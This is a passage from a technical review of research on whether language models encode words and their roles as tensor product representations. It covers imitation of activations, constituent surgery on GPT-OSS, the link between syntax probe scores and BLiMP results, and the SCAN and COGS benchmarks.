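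That regularity can be very weak. In a control experiment with lists of letters, McCoy and colleagues gave every pairing of letter and position its own random vector and represented a list as the sum of these vectors. They never trained this atomic code, but decoders that learned to read it still copied lists with more than 99 percent accuracy. So even exact recovery of new texts doesn't distinguish an atomic code from a tensor product representation.

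### Imitating the activation

To study the form of the code, McCoy and colleagues used a method called DISCOVER, which several of them had introduced in 2019 for an older type of network. It tries to imitate the activations with vectors that are TPRs by construction:

1. Choose a role scheme, a rule that gives each word in a text a role.
2. Give each word and each role a vector, combine them with the TPR formula, and pass the result through a linear map to get a vector as long as the activation.
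3. Adjust the word vectors, the role vectors and the map until the imitations are as close as possible to the real activations.
4. Build the imitation for a new text and feed it to the decoder that learned to read the real activations.

The score is the percentage of texts the decoder rebuilds exactly. The decoder never trains on imitations, so it can't adapt to them. McCoy and colleagues also rescaled the activation's dimensions to have the same spread, because a few with very large values could otherwise dominate the fit.

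The choice of role scheme matters most. Here are five schemes applied to "The painter helped the tall spy":

| Word | Left-to-right | Bidirectional | Predecessor | Syntactic | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1st | 1st, 6th from end | start of text | determiner of subject | present |
| painter | 2nd | 2nd, 5th from end | after "the" | subject | present |
| helped | 3rd | 3rd, 4th from end | after "painter" | main verb | present |
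| the | 4th | 4th, 3rd from end | after "helped" | determiner of object | present |
| tall | 5th | 5th, 2nd from end | after "the" | adjective of object | present |
| spy | 6th | 6th, last | after "tall" | object | present |

McCoy and colleagues used left-to-right roles only for lists of letters and predecessor roles only for lists of words, but a single sentence illustrates all the role schemes.

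The schemes make different predictions when a word moves but keeps its grammatical role. If the sentence becomes "The kind painter helped the tall spy", "painter" moves from second to third place but is still the subject. The formula must then add the same vector for "painter" in both sentences if it uses syntactic roles, but can add different vectors if it uses left-to-right roles. A reader who knows the grammar should be able to rebuild the sentence from either set of roles, so if only one scheme imitates the activations well, the reason is how it encodes the information, not how much it contains.

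Whatever the scheme, the formula is quite restrictive. With left-to-right roles, for instance, the vectors for lists of letters must satisfy

QMZ − QS + VS = VMZ

because Q in first place and S in second place cancel out. Nothing forces a trained network to obey such equations. An atomic code would obey them too, however, since it also adds one vector per pairing.

### Small networks and lists of letters

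McCoy and colleagues first tested DISCOVER on small networks whose task determined what they had to represent. They trained four types of network to copy lists of up to six letters, reverse them, or interleave them by alternating between the start and the end. One type was a transformer with a bottleneck, whose output stage could read only the activation at the first letter, so this vector had to encode the whole list.

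With bidirectional roles, the imitations' average accuracy was above 99 percent for 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 percent for the bottleneck transformer that reversed lists.

The role schemes that fit best were mostly those that suited the task, and having more roles did not guarantee a good fit. In one type of network trained to reverse lists, right-to-left roles did nearly as well as bidirectional ones, while left-to-right roles did poorly, even though both one-way schemes have six roles. In networks trained to copy, left-to-right roles generally did better than right-to-left ones. Bag-of-words roles failed on copying, reversing and interleaving, but did reasonably well on networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter. On the first three tasks, a scheme that described each letter by its two neighbors did worse than the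 bidirectional scheme in every type of network, although it had 729 roles and the bidirectional scheme had only 21.

### Word order beats grammar at the period

On the lists of words, imitations with bidirectional roles worked about as well as the language models' real activations. Predecessor roles did much worse, even though there were 301 of them and only 12 bidirectional roles. On the simple sentences, the roles of subject, verb and object gave a perfect score, but each of these roles always has the same position in those sentences.

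In the complex sentences, where a word's position no longer indicates its grammatical role, the bidirectional roles clearly did best. This surprised McCoy and colleagues, because structural probes and similar methods had found so much syntax in language models. Their decoders may have favored a code for word order because they output plain strings of words. They therefore trained new decoders to output the sentence's constituency tree or dependency tree and fed them the same imitations, but the bidirectional roles still did best.

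They conclude that the period's vector mainly encodes word order, and that a decoder can learn to do the parsing itself. This is an example of the earlier concern about powerful probes. The vectors at other tokens may hold more syntax.

A code for word order would also help explain why Denning and colleagues found role reversals more similar to the original sentence than passives were. Changing "The author saved the lawyer" to "The lawyer saved the author" only swaps two words, while the passive also makes the sentence longer, which shifts every word relative to the start, the end or both.

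The comparison between positional and syntactic schemes was not entirely even. McCoy and colleagues tested only one syntactic scheme, which they designed by hand, and a different analysis or a mixture of syntax and position might have fit better. Bidirectional roles also encode the length of the sentence, which in a small artificial grammar provides some information about the construction.

Attention should also produce roughly a TPR-like code for position. If attention weights depended only on position, the weights that all the heads give to the second word would together act as a role vector for "second", and the heads' summed output would be exactly a TPR passed through a linear map. Real weights also depend on the words, and the layers include operations other than attention, so the match is only approximate. Still, some of DISCOVER's success may come from the architecture rather than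 from anything the model learned about language. Fitting the same formulas to an untrained transformer would show how much.

### Imitations that work better than the originals

On the complex sentences, the decoders often did much better with imitations than with the real activations they were trained on. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, an open 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, accuracy was 0.71 with the real activations and 0.96 with imitations that used bidirectional roles.

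McCoy and colleagues think this shows that the activations have a symbolic structure that the model realizes imperfectly. The decoder learns to rely on that structure and makes mistakes when an activation deviates from it. The imitation has the structure without the deviations, so the decoder makes fewer mistakes on it. They connect this to Smolensky's old position that neural networks approach symbol systems in the limit but never quite become them. They argue that the structure must be present in some sense, because otherwise a decoder trained only on real activations would not have come to depend on it.

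The rise may occur simply because DISCOVER builds an imitation from the words and roles of the test sentence, not from its activation. The imitation can therefore contain information that the activation lacks or holds in a form the decoder misreads. Suppose one number in the activation is 1 when the runner is the subject and −1 when the magician is, except that other words reverse its sign in one sentence out of five. A decoder that uses the sign is right 80 percent of the time. A formula that receives only the subject can at best produce the average, which is 0.6 for the runner and −0.6 for the magician. Both averages have the correct sign, so the decoder gets every imitation right.

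In this example, the score rises from 80 to 100 percent only because the averages differ, and it would also rise with an atomic code. The rise is good evidence that the pairings of words and positions have consistent average effects on the activation. It is weaker evidence for a symbolic code with added noise, because the deviations from those averages may not be noise.

The deviations from a tensor product representation (TPR) can't be random in the usual sense, since a model that reads the same sentence twice computes essentially the same activation. Zhang and McCoy fitted a TPR to sentences like "the actor will see the chef", in which only the subject, verb and object vary. It accounted for more than 90 percent of the variation in three models built to produce sentence vectors, but for the vectors at language models' periods they report only that it accounted for more than 60 percent.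 Since only three words vary, the remainder, apart from any error in the fitting, must come from combinations of words that a sum of separate pairings can't express. McCoy and colleagues say that the deviations could be noise but might also help a network combine systematic rules with statistical knowledge.

Training the decoder on many more sentences would help separate these explanations. If its accuracy on real activations rose from 0.71 toward the 0.96 found for the formula, the decoder would have caused most of the original errors. Until then, 0.71 measures only how often the decoder recovered a complex sentence from that layer.

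### What a close fit leaves open

DISCOVER tests only the roles that an experimenter proposes. If all the proposed schemes fit badly, the code may still be a TPR with roles that nobody proposed. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, but McCoy and colleagues specified them in order to study how the models encode structure without also having to discover that structure.

A good fit doesn't prove that the model uses the proposed roles, because a richer scheme can reproduce a simpler one. For example, bidirectional roles distinguish "second of five" from "second of six", but if fitting assigns the same vector to all roles that share a position from the left, the result is equivalent to the left-to-right scheme. To find out which distinctions the model makes, one would have to simplify a successful scheme until it no longer fit. McCoy and colleagues did not do this because they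 only wanted to know whether some TPR fits.

The TPR formula with a linear map also covers a whole family of codes. Many other vector codes bind two vectors by multiplying them number by number. If cats is (2, 3) and subject is (4, 5), this gives (8, 15), while the tensor product gives the full grid:

```
 8  10
12  15
```

The shorter code is the diagonal of the grid, which a linear map can extract. According to McCoy and colleagues, all the major codes of this kind are special cases of their formula, so one can't tell from a successful fit which code a network uses. They accept this limit because their claim is about what these codes share, which is binding by multiplication and combination by addition.

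The atomic code is a more serious alternative, because the formula can mimic it when the vectors have enough dimensions to be linearly independent. They had enough for the simple sentences, which contain 96 nouns and verbs in three roles, because the fitted word and role vectors had 100 dimensions each. The perfect score on those sentences therefore does not rule out an atomic code. In the control experiment with random vectors, DISCOVER also approximated the atomic code well when the test contained only pairings used in the fitting. Results on withheld pairings, covered in the next section, can distinguish an atomic code from one that follows the formula.

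### One formula behind several methods

If activations really are TPRs, other methods of interpretation should work because of that structure. Zhang and McCoy tested this by fitting the formula and then calculating what those methods normally obtain by training or by running the model again. Besides linear probes, they derived three kinds of result:

- **Analogies:** the change from "actor" to "chef" as subject should shift the vector by the same amount whatever the verb and object are. The calculated shifts worked as well as shifts measured between real sentences, or better.
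- **Sparse autoencoders:** each pairing, such as actor-as-subject, should have its own feature. In GPT-OSS, a calculated feature was more active on a sentence with its pairing than on one without it 99.9 percent of the time, compared with 97.9 percent for an autoencoder trained in a standard way. In Qwen3-8B, the two figures were 94.9 and 94.1 percent.
- **Activation patching:** adding a calculated difference between two words should have the same effect as copying in an activation from another run. Across layers and tokens, the effects of the two methods had a correlation of at least 0.9998 in all three language models.

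This is a neat unification, but much of it would hold for any code that adds up one vector per pairing. In the analogies, everything except the subject cancels out whether or not the code is atomic. The word vectors shared by the calculated subject and object probes are specific to TPRs. But even with shared word vectors, the formula may have had room to treat each pairing separately. In the patching experiment, for example, the word vectors had 128 dimensions, while the sentences were built from only 82 occupations and verbs.

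Studies of a board game show the same difficulty more clearly. OthelloGPT is a small transformer trained only on the moves of Othello games. Earlier researchers found that linear probes can read the board state from its activations. Each of the 64 squares is empty or holds a piece of the current player or the opponent, so a linear probe must learn 192 directions. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) replaced these with one vector per square, one vector per state and a map that binds them. This probe was still 99 percent accurate with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304. A generic compression of the linear probes to about the same size was only 85 percent accurate.

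The accuracy alone is weak evidence about OthelloGPT, though, because Lee and colleagues' probe was also 99 percent accurate when trained on an artificial atomic code, the sum of a random vector for each pairing of square and state. The learned square vectors are better evidence. For OthelloGPT, roughly 60 percent of a square's nearest neighbors among these vectors were its actual neighbors on the board. Row and column distances between squares explained 54 percent of the variation in how similar the vectors were, compared with 24 percent for the random code. The activations thus contain some information about the board's layout, but Lee and colleagues decline to claim that the model represents the board as a TPR.

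A probe can also impose a code of the researchers' choosing. Bronzini, Nicolini and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperdimensional Probe*, trained a network to translate a language model's activations into a code that binds by multiplying number by number. They gave each of 2,996 concepts a random vector of 4,096 numbers, each 1 or −1. The target code for "Denmark is to krone as Mexico is to" was

Denmark × krone + Mexico × peso

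with each number then reduced to its sign. Multiplying this by the vector for Mexico brings back an approximate vector for peso, because 1 × 1 and −1 × −1 both equal 1. Across six models, the method found the missing word in 83 percent of cases on average.

The researchers provided the random vectors, so this success doesn't show that the language models bind in the same way. The translating network also has at least 55 million parameters, and its training included the same word pairs as the test, in a different sentence pattern. It could have learned that peso goes with Mexico and supplied the answer itself. Bronzini and colleagues took several precautions against such effects but acknowledge that they couldn't directly measure how well these worked. They also acknowledge that their one-way translation rules out a causal test.

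McCoy and colleagues point out a related limit of the period experiments, which reproduced the behavior of their own decoder rather than that of the language model. The model's later layers might ignore the word order that the decoder recovers so well. To show that the model uses this structure, researchers would have to put an imitated or edited activation back into the model.

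## Editing roles and fillers inside a working model

McCoy and colleagues did this with GPT-OSS. In this part of their work, the language model itself generates an answer from the imitations, without a trained decoder, so the imitations have to contain whatever information from the input is needed to produce that answer.

### Replacing the whole input

They gave GPT-OSS six tasks:

| Task | Input | Correct answer |
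|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 7 + -6 * 3 | -11 |
| Syllogisms | Two premises and four possible conclusions | The first conclusion that follows |
| Code | Two short Python functions, two lists of letters, and a call that applies one function to one list | The resulting list |
| Passives | The spy helped the poet. | The poet was helped by the spy. |
| Tense | The spy helped the poet. | The spy helps the poet. |
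| Questions | The spy would help the poet. | Would the spy help the poet? |

Many of the sentences were longer, with adjectives, prepositional phrases or relative clauses attached to the subject or object. Without edits, GPT-OSS got 76 percent of the syllogisms right, 94 percent of the passives and more than 96 percent of the items in each of the other tasks.

Each prompt began with instructions and at least one worked example, which stayed the same throughout a task. McCoy and colleagues left the activations for that part unchanged. They replaced the activations for the rest of the prompt, at all 25 layers, with imitations built from the tensor product formula. GPT-OSS therefore did not process the new input itself. When it generated the answer, the answer's tokens attended to the imitations.

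As in the period experiments, they had to choose a role scheme, but now every token needed an imitation. They wanted to know whether each activation holds only its own word or earlier words too, and whether the roles depend on the task. Here are the five schemes, applied to the activation at "poet" in "The spy helped the poet":

| Scheme | What the activation at "poet" contains |
|---|---|
| Word order, own word | "poet" as the fifth word |
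| Word order, all words so far | All five words, each with its bidirectional position |
| Task roles, own word | "poet" as the object noun |
| Task roles, all words so far | All five words, each with its own role and the role of "poet" |
| Bag of words | All five words, with no positions |

In the fourth scheme, "spy" has the role "subject noun, seen from the object noun" at "poet" and "subject noun, seen from the verb" at "helped". McCoy and colleagues combined roles this way because one word may affect different tokens differently. In "The tall poet helped the spy", for example, "tall" probably matters more to the activation at "poet" than to the one at "spy". For code, the task roles included "second letter of the list named x". For arithmetic, the roles specified a number's place, its sign and the operators before it.

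The scheme that used task roles and included all the words so far worked best on all six tasks. With these imitations, GPT-OSS's accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of normal, with the largest gap in arithmetic. Schemes with only one word per activation did worse, so the activations seem to combine several role-filler pairs.

The evidence for task-specific roles is weaker, especially in the three language tasks, where a scheme using word order with all the words so far did nearly as well as the best scheme. The best scheme also had more roles in five of the six tasks (185 against 94 in arithmetic, for example), but in syllogisms it did better with fewer (1,772 against 1,956).

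The arithmetic result also suggests that GPT-OSS can do the multiplication while it writes the answer. For 7 + -6 * 3, the formula adds a separate contribution for each number and has no term for the product of -6 and 3. The model still got nearly as many answers right as usual.

The score counts correct answers, whether or not they match the model's usual ones. GPT-OSS could have kept its 76 percent on syllogisms while getting different problems right. The experiment shows that the formula supplies enough for the tasks, but not that the model responds to each part separately. To test that, McCoy and colleagues changed one part at a time.

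### Constituent surgery

Soulos, McCoy and colleagues (2019) introduced this kind of edit, which they called constituent surgery, in *Discovering the Compositional Structure of Vector Representations with Role Learning Networks*. They used a small recurrent network that reads a command word by word into a single vector and then writes out a series of actions. For "jump opposite left", the correct output is two left turns and a jump. They subtracted the term for "opposite" from that command's vector and added the term for "around". The output should then alternate between left turns and jumps, as it does for "jump around left". Such edits usually worked, even when they made several in a row on one vector.

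That study used a learned role scheme, which reproduced about 95 percent of the network's outputs, compared with only 44 percent for the best hand-designed scheme. Soulos and colleagues left out transformers because transformers spread a sentence over many vectors, which also complicates the analysis of GPT-OSS.

The edits described so far replace one word with another. Surgery can also keep the word and change its role. Suppose the input is "The economists stopped the polite tourists" and the aim is to make the model respond as if the economists were the polite ones. In a toy code, let polite be (1, 2), and let the roles of subject adjective and object adjective be (1, 0) and (1, 1):

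```
polite as             polite as
object adjective      subject adjective      net change

     1  1                  1  0                0  -1
     2  2                  2  0                0  -2
```

Subtracting the first grid and adding the second is the same as adding the net change. Before the edit, unbinding the object adjective returns (1, 2), the vector for "polite", and unbinding the subject adjective returns (0, 0). After the edit, the two results are swapped. The terms for "economists", "stopped" and "tourists" stay the same.

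In GPT-OSS, one such change isn't enough, because the formula puts a trace of "polite" in every activation from that word on. In "The polite economists stopped the tourists", the adjective would also come before "economists" and "stopped", so these need a trace too. According to the formula, the edit requires these changes, among others:

| Token | Subtract | Add |
|---|---|---|
| economists | | polite as subject adjective |
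| stopped | | polite as subject adjective |
| tourists | polite as object adjective | polite as subject adjective |
| period | polite as object adjective | polite as subject adjective |

Each of these terms also includes the role of the token it is in, and each layer has its own version of the term. Unlike the full replacement, surgery leaves the rest of the activation unchanged, including anything the formula fails to capture. It computes the change from the formula, whereas patching copies activations from a run on the desired sentence.

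McCoy and colleagues first tried surgery on their small letter networks, where it worked almost perfectly, and on period vectors, where their decoders handled edited vectors nearly as well as unedited ones. In GPT-OSS they tested 31 kinds of edit, with 100 examples of each. The average accuracy was 0.903. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change a number | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
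| Swap two numbers | Arithmetic | 0.978 |
| Change a letter in a list | Code | 0.99 |
| Change how often a function repeats a list | Code | 1.00 |
| Change which function the code calls | Code | 0.95 |
| Move a letter from one list to the other | Code | 0.950 |
| Move an adjective from object to subject | Tense | 0.980 |
| Move a prepositional phrase from object to subject | Tense | 0.892 |
| Move a relative clause from object to subject | Tense | 0.958 |

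Most of these are well above the overall average, so the remaining kinds must have averaged less than 90 percent.

The edits affected more than the word or phrase that changed. Changing 3 to 8 in -2 + 3 * -4 should change the answer from -14 to -34, which the model has to calculate. Moving a relative clause can also change a verb. In the present tense, "the tourist who visited the poet" becomes "the tourist who visits the poet", but if the clause moves to "the economists", the model has to produce "visit" instead.

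GPT-OSS also has no ready-made position vectors that the edits could be changing. Some transformers add a vector for each position to the residual stream at the start, but GPT-OSS uses position only when attention compares tokens. The model must therefore have computed any information its activations contain about a word's place in the sentence.

### Editing only the word itself

Surgery changes many activations, and perhaps most of those changes are unnecessary. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the edits on only the tokens directly involved and left the traces in other activations unchanged.

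This worked almost as well as the full version when the edit changed a word, but accuracy dropped substantially when the edit changed a role. GPT-OSS thus seems to read a word's identity from the word's own token, while information about the word's place in the sentence is spread over several tokens. The result for word identity fits Bogdan and Lindsey's finding that their model answered questions about Alice's trait from the tokens about Alice.

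The second half may help explain why Dawlah and colleagues couldn't change the roles that their probes decoded so well. They pushed one token's activation at one layer in a direction fitted to a person's role. In the larger Gemma model, this changed the binding about as much as pushing in a direction fitted to someone who wasn't in the sentence. If roles are spread over many tokens and layers, editing a single activation may leave most of the information intact. This explanation is uncertain because a check of their editing method had failed and they used different models.

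### Word order or sentence structure

Word-order roles had done nearly as well as task roles on the language tasks, so the edits might only be changing a word's place in line. To test this, McCoy and colleagues looked for pairs of edits that are the same in terms of word order but different in terms of grammar. These are the outputs before and after two such edits:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
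| Edit 1 | The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian. | The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian. |
| Edit 2 | The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian. | The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian. |

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth. Edit 1 moves it from a phrase modifying the subject to the object, and Edit 2 moves it from the object to a phrase modifying the object. If the model encodes only word order, each edit should also work on the other sentence, but if it encodes grammatical role, the swapped edits should fail.

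McCoy and colleagues tried this on passives and tense, with prepositional phrases and relative clauses, moving the adjective toward the start or the end of the sentence. There were two matching and two swapped combinations in each case:

| Task | Structure | Direction | Matching edits | Swapped edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passives | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Passives | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 0.94 | 0.03, 0.00 |
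| Passives | Relative clause | Later | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.00, 0.03 |
| Passives | Relative clause | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.53, 0.07 |
| Tense | Prepositional phrase | Later | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Tense | Prepositional phrase | Earlier | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.03, 0.07 |
| Tense | Relative clause | Later | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.04, 0.38 |
| Tense | Relative clause | Earlier | 0.98, 1.00 | 0.39, 0.61 |

The swapped edits almost never worked with prepositional phrases, which is hard to explain if the edits only changed word order. With relative clauses, some swapped edits worked about half the time. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits are sensitive to structure and not driven purely by position, and the results support this. The relative-clause results suggest that position still has some influence, or that the vectors for some grammatical roles are similar enough to be interchangeable.

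By contrast, word order fit the period vectors much better. The two results are compatible if GPT-OSS keeps more grammatical information at the words themselves than at the period.

### Pairings left out of the fit

Surgery would also work on an atomic code, as long as the fitting had included both the old pairing and the new one.

McCoy and colleagues therefore refitted the formula without certain pairings. For example, the texts used for fitting might include "scientist" in other roles, and other nouns as subjects, but never "scientist" as a subject. They then imitated the activations for texts with the missing pairing by combining the fitted vectors for "scientist" and "subject". If the code were atomic, the result would not help predict the real activation.

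An atomic code can still produce some correct answers by elimination. Suppose the text is a list of six letters, A M C D Q W, and the fitting never included A in first place, C in third or D in fourth. The formula can place M, Q and W. Even if the reader knows that the missing letters are A, C and D, it has to guess which goes where, and only one of the six possible arrangements is right. With n missing pairings, the chance is 1/n!:

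| Missing pairings | Correct by guessing (%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.8 |

This baseline is generous because it assumes the reader always knows which words are in the text. It also means that a perfect score with one missing pairing is no evidence of a shared rule.

The formula can mimic an atomic code if its vectors have enough dimensions, so McCoy and colleagues added a penalty to the fitting that pushes unneeded dimensions of the word and role vectors to zero. The penalty was essential for the period vectors. In trial runs on three models, texts with five missing pairings scored 0 percent without it and 86 to 90 percent with it. In the final tests, all seven models scored well above the baseline, except in some cases at the first layer.

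As a check, they ran the same test on the random atomic code from their control experiment and on an artificial TPR. With missing pairings, the formula succeeded on the TPR and failed completely on the atomic code.

On GPT-OSS, the results for larger numbers of missing pairings were well above the baseline for every task except arithmetic. The trial runs, which McCoy and colleagues used to set the strength of the penalty, give an idea of the differences. With two missing pairings, guessing would score 50 percent:

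| Task | Without penalty (%) | With best penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 8 | 43 |
| Syllogisms | 79 | 94 |
| Code | 93 | 100 |
| Passives | 100 | 100 |
| Tense | 100 | 100 |
| Questions | 100 | 100 |

For arithmetic, 50 percent is too low a baseline, because swapping two numbers that are multiplied together doesn't change the answer. So arithmetic passed the replacement test and the surgery test (97.8 percent for changing a number), but failed the one test that can detect a shared rule. An atomic code would produce this pattern. The formula may also have had too little data to fit, since there were only three places for a number and the fitting left each digit from 1 to 9 out of one of them.

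The perfect scores on the language tasks are weaker evidence than they look. The residual stream at "scientist" starts with the same vector whatever the word's role, so some consistency across roles comes from the architecture. A model could also add a role vector to the word vector at each word's token, much as Feng and Steinhardt's models added tags. The formula can reproduce such a sum, which would also work for new pairings. Addition would not be enough in a period vector, which has to hold all the words at once, so the period results are better evidence of binding by multiplication.

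McCoy and colleagues also chose rigid sentence patterns for the test so that leaving a word out of a grammatical role would also leave it out of the corresponding position. A rule based on position would then do as well as one based on grammar.

Most importantly, these pairings were withheld only from the formula. GPT-OSS's training data very probably includes "scientist" as a subject many times, so the test doesn't show what the model would do with a pairing absent from that data.

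### Whether the parts have effects

Fodor and McLaughlin argued that the constituents of a tensor product are not really present in the vector and so cannot cause anything. In GPT-OSS, subtracting one term and adding another usually changes the output in the way the formula predicts. The outputs are whole sentences, lists or numbers, which a random disturbance of the activations would rarely get exactly right. The swapped edits provide a further control, since they come from the same formula but most of them fail when applied to the wrong sentence. The model's processing therefore has the kind of sensitivity to which word has which role that Fodor and McLaughlin doubted a network could have, even though the model stores no separate vector for "polite as object adjective".

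The edits still fail about one time in ten. McCoy and colleagues see this as support for Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbol systems. But a failure could also come from the formula, because its fitted vectors are estimates and the researchers chose its roles by hand. The 0.903 figure measures how well this formula controls GPT-OSS, so it can't show how close the model is to being symbolic.

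The figure also comes from only one model, GPT-OSS. The experiments took more than 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors, and McCoy and colleagues did not repeat them on another model. The closest evidence from other models is Zhang and McCoy's patching experiment, which included OLMo-2-13B and Qwen3-8B. But it only replaced one subject with another in a fixed type of sentence and never moved a word to a new role.

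In the three language tasks, every input sentence was active, so the subject of a clause was always the agent. The edits could therefore have changed either grammatical roles, such as subject, or thematic roles, such as agent. Using passive sentences as inputs would help to distinguish the two.

Nobody knows how GPT-OSS builds these activations. McCoy and colleagues assumed the same list of pairs at every layer, although some layers may contain only part of it, so their results don't show at which layer the model identifies "economists" as the subject. Soulos and colleagues had proposed studying how their recurrent network builds its vector by tracking it as each new word arrives. In a transformer, one could fit the formula with fewer pairs at each layer and look for the first layer where leaving out the subject role makes the imitations fail.

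## Whether recoverable structure predicts compositional behavior

In GPT-OSS, edits to the recovered structure usually changed the output as predicted. This doesn't show that models with more recoverable structure are better at grammar, or that the structure helps a model handle combinations absent from its training data. To test either idea, researchers have to measure behavior as well as activations.

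### Probe scores and grammar scores in 32 models

Agarwal and colleagues measured behavior with BLiMP, a widely used test of English grammar made up of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable, but the same sentence with "aggravates" is not. A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, sorted into 13 groups such as subject-verb agreement.

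They used newspaper text to train three syntax probes on the activations of each of 32 models: the structural probe, which fits distances between activations to distances in the dependency tree; a variant that rotates the activations and then rescales each dimension; and the head-word probe. They then measured how much of the tree each probe recovered from BLiMP's acceptable sentences.

A model with generally better activations might do well on both syntax probes and grammar tests for reasons unrelated to syntax. Agarwal and colleagues therefore added a control probe, which predicts how far apart two words with the same part of speech are in GloVe, an older set of word vectors that ignores context. If this probe's accuracy predicted grammar scores as well as the syntax probes' accuracy did, recovered trees would not be a convincing explanation of the scores.

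They then fitted a straight line from each probe's scores to the models' BLiMP scores:

| Probe | Coefficient | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |
| Control | 0.127 | 0.165 | 0.032 |

With a coefficient of 0.133, a model whose structural probe found 10 percentage points more of the links would be expected to score about 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The probe scores account for about 5 percent of the differences between models (adjusted R²). None of the four relations is statistically significant, and the control did about as well as the best syntax probe.

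Among the 13 groups, only anaphor agreement showed a significant relation, tested with pairs like "The girls saw themselves" and "The girls saw herself". The structural probe's scores accounted for 27 percent of the differences between models in this group, and its variant's scores for 36 percent, but the head-word probe's scores did not predict these differences. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that the relation is real, because the control probe predicted another group just as well. It accounted for 30 percent of the differences on irregular forms such as "broke" and "broken", though nothing in its training concerned verb forms.

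However, the control did not predict anaphor agreement, and adding it to the structural probe's equation left the coefficient almost unchanged. The exception therefore passed the check designed for it. There is still reason to doubt it, because an unrelated probe can fit equally well in one of 13 groups. Testing a new set of models would show whether the exception holds for them too.

### Individual sentences

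Most of a sentence's tree is irrelevant to judging any one pair. To choose between "aggravate" and "aggravates", a model needs to connect the verb with "prints" and not with "vase". Agarwal and colleagues called this connection the critical edge. On four difficult sets, two on agreement and two on questions, they compared whether the probe found the edge with whether the model judged the pair correctly. In three of the four, for most models, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed only 40 to 60 percent of the time.

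This figure depends heavily on how often the model and the probe each succeed, so it can't simply be compared to a coin toss. Suppose the model judges 90 of 100 pairs correctly and the probe finds the edge in 50. If the model is right on all 50 of those pairs, the two match on 60 pairs, with 50 joint successes and 10 joint failures. If the 50 instead include all 10 pairs the model gets wrong, they match on only 40. Agreement therefore stays between 40 and 60 percent, however strongly the two are linked. A better measure would compare how often the model is right when the probe finds the edge with how often it is right when the probe misses it.

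They also compared the probe's scores on sentences from correctly judged pairs with its scores on the rest, for each model and each of the 67 sets. Only 8 sets had significantly better trees for the correctly judged pairs in at least five models. This test is stronger evidence of a weak link because it compares sentences within the same model.

### Limits of the comparison

The main analysis found no statistically significant relation, but a sample of 32 models is too small to rule out a modest one. The coefficient and its p-value imply a 95 percent confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.30 for the structural probe. At the upper end, a 10-point increase in recovered links would go with a 3-point increase on BLiMP, which is not negligible if most models already score high.

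The models are also related to one another and differ in many ways at once. Four are GPT-2 models, four are Pythia models and five are Llama models. Some are bidirectional, so Agarwal and colleagues had to compute their sentence probabilities differently. A relation that holds within one family could disappear when the families are pooled. Also, if every model's activations contain enough syntax for BLiMP, small differences in how easily a linear probe can recover it would not matter.

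None of the models has more than 8 billion parameters, and size may matter here. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) used a probe for acceptability and compared its choices on BLiMP with those based on sentence probability. The probe did worse in small models, by up to 13.4 percentage points, but the gap shrank as models grew and then reversed, with the probe up to 6.9 points ahead. This probe doesn't recover trees, so the result doesn't contradict Agarwal and colleagues, but it shows that the relation between probe results and model probabilities can change with scale.

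Acceptability is also a limited outcome. "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" are equally acceptable, so a model could do well on BLiMP while confusing who punched whom. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that BLiMP covers core phenomena likely to occur in any collection of natural text, and suggests testing rarer ones. A model's training data may therefore contain many examples of every relevant pattern. To test whether structure helps a model handle new patterns, an experimenter has to know which patterns were missing from that data.

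### SCAN and COGS

SCAN and COGS test compositional generalization, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Both come with their own training sets, from which the designers left out particular combinations.

In SCAN (Lake and Baroni, 2018), a network translates commands into actions. For "look opposite left twice", the correct output is two left turns and a look, then the same three actions again. In one version, "jump" appears in training only by itself, while the test uses it in longer commands such as "jump opposite right". Other verbs do appear in those positions during training, so a person would find the test trivial.

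Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020) uses sentences closer to ordinary English, and the output is a logical form. Here is a training item in slightly simplified notation:

```
A hedgehog ate the cake.

hedgehog(x1), cake(x4), eat.agent(x2, x1), eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

The numbers are word positions, counted from zero. The theme is roughly what earlier sections called the patient. In training, "hedgehog" is always a subject. The test includes "The baby liked the hedgehog", where the hedgehog is x4 and the theme.

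Most of COGS tests such lexical generalization, in which a known word appears in a new position. A smaller part tests structural generalization, in which a type of phrase appears in a new position. For example, phrases like "the cake on the plate" occur only as objects in training, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". In the test they appear as subjects, as in "The cake on the table burned".

### Early scores

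In the first tests on COGS, networks scored 96 to 99 percent on new sentences of the kinds they had trained on, but only 16 to 35 percent on new combinations, according to the summary in *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026). *COGS* reports that scores also varied widely between copies of the same network that differed only in their random starting values, with a standard deviation of 6 to 8 points.

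Much of the lexical problem disappeared within two years. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, collected scores for later systems. These are some of them:

| System | Known word in a new position (%) | "The cake on the table" as subject (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with better training settings (2021) | 95 | 0 |
| BART, pretrained | 91 | 0 |
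| T5, pretrained | 97 | 0 |
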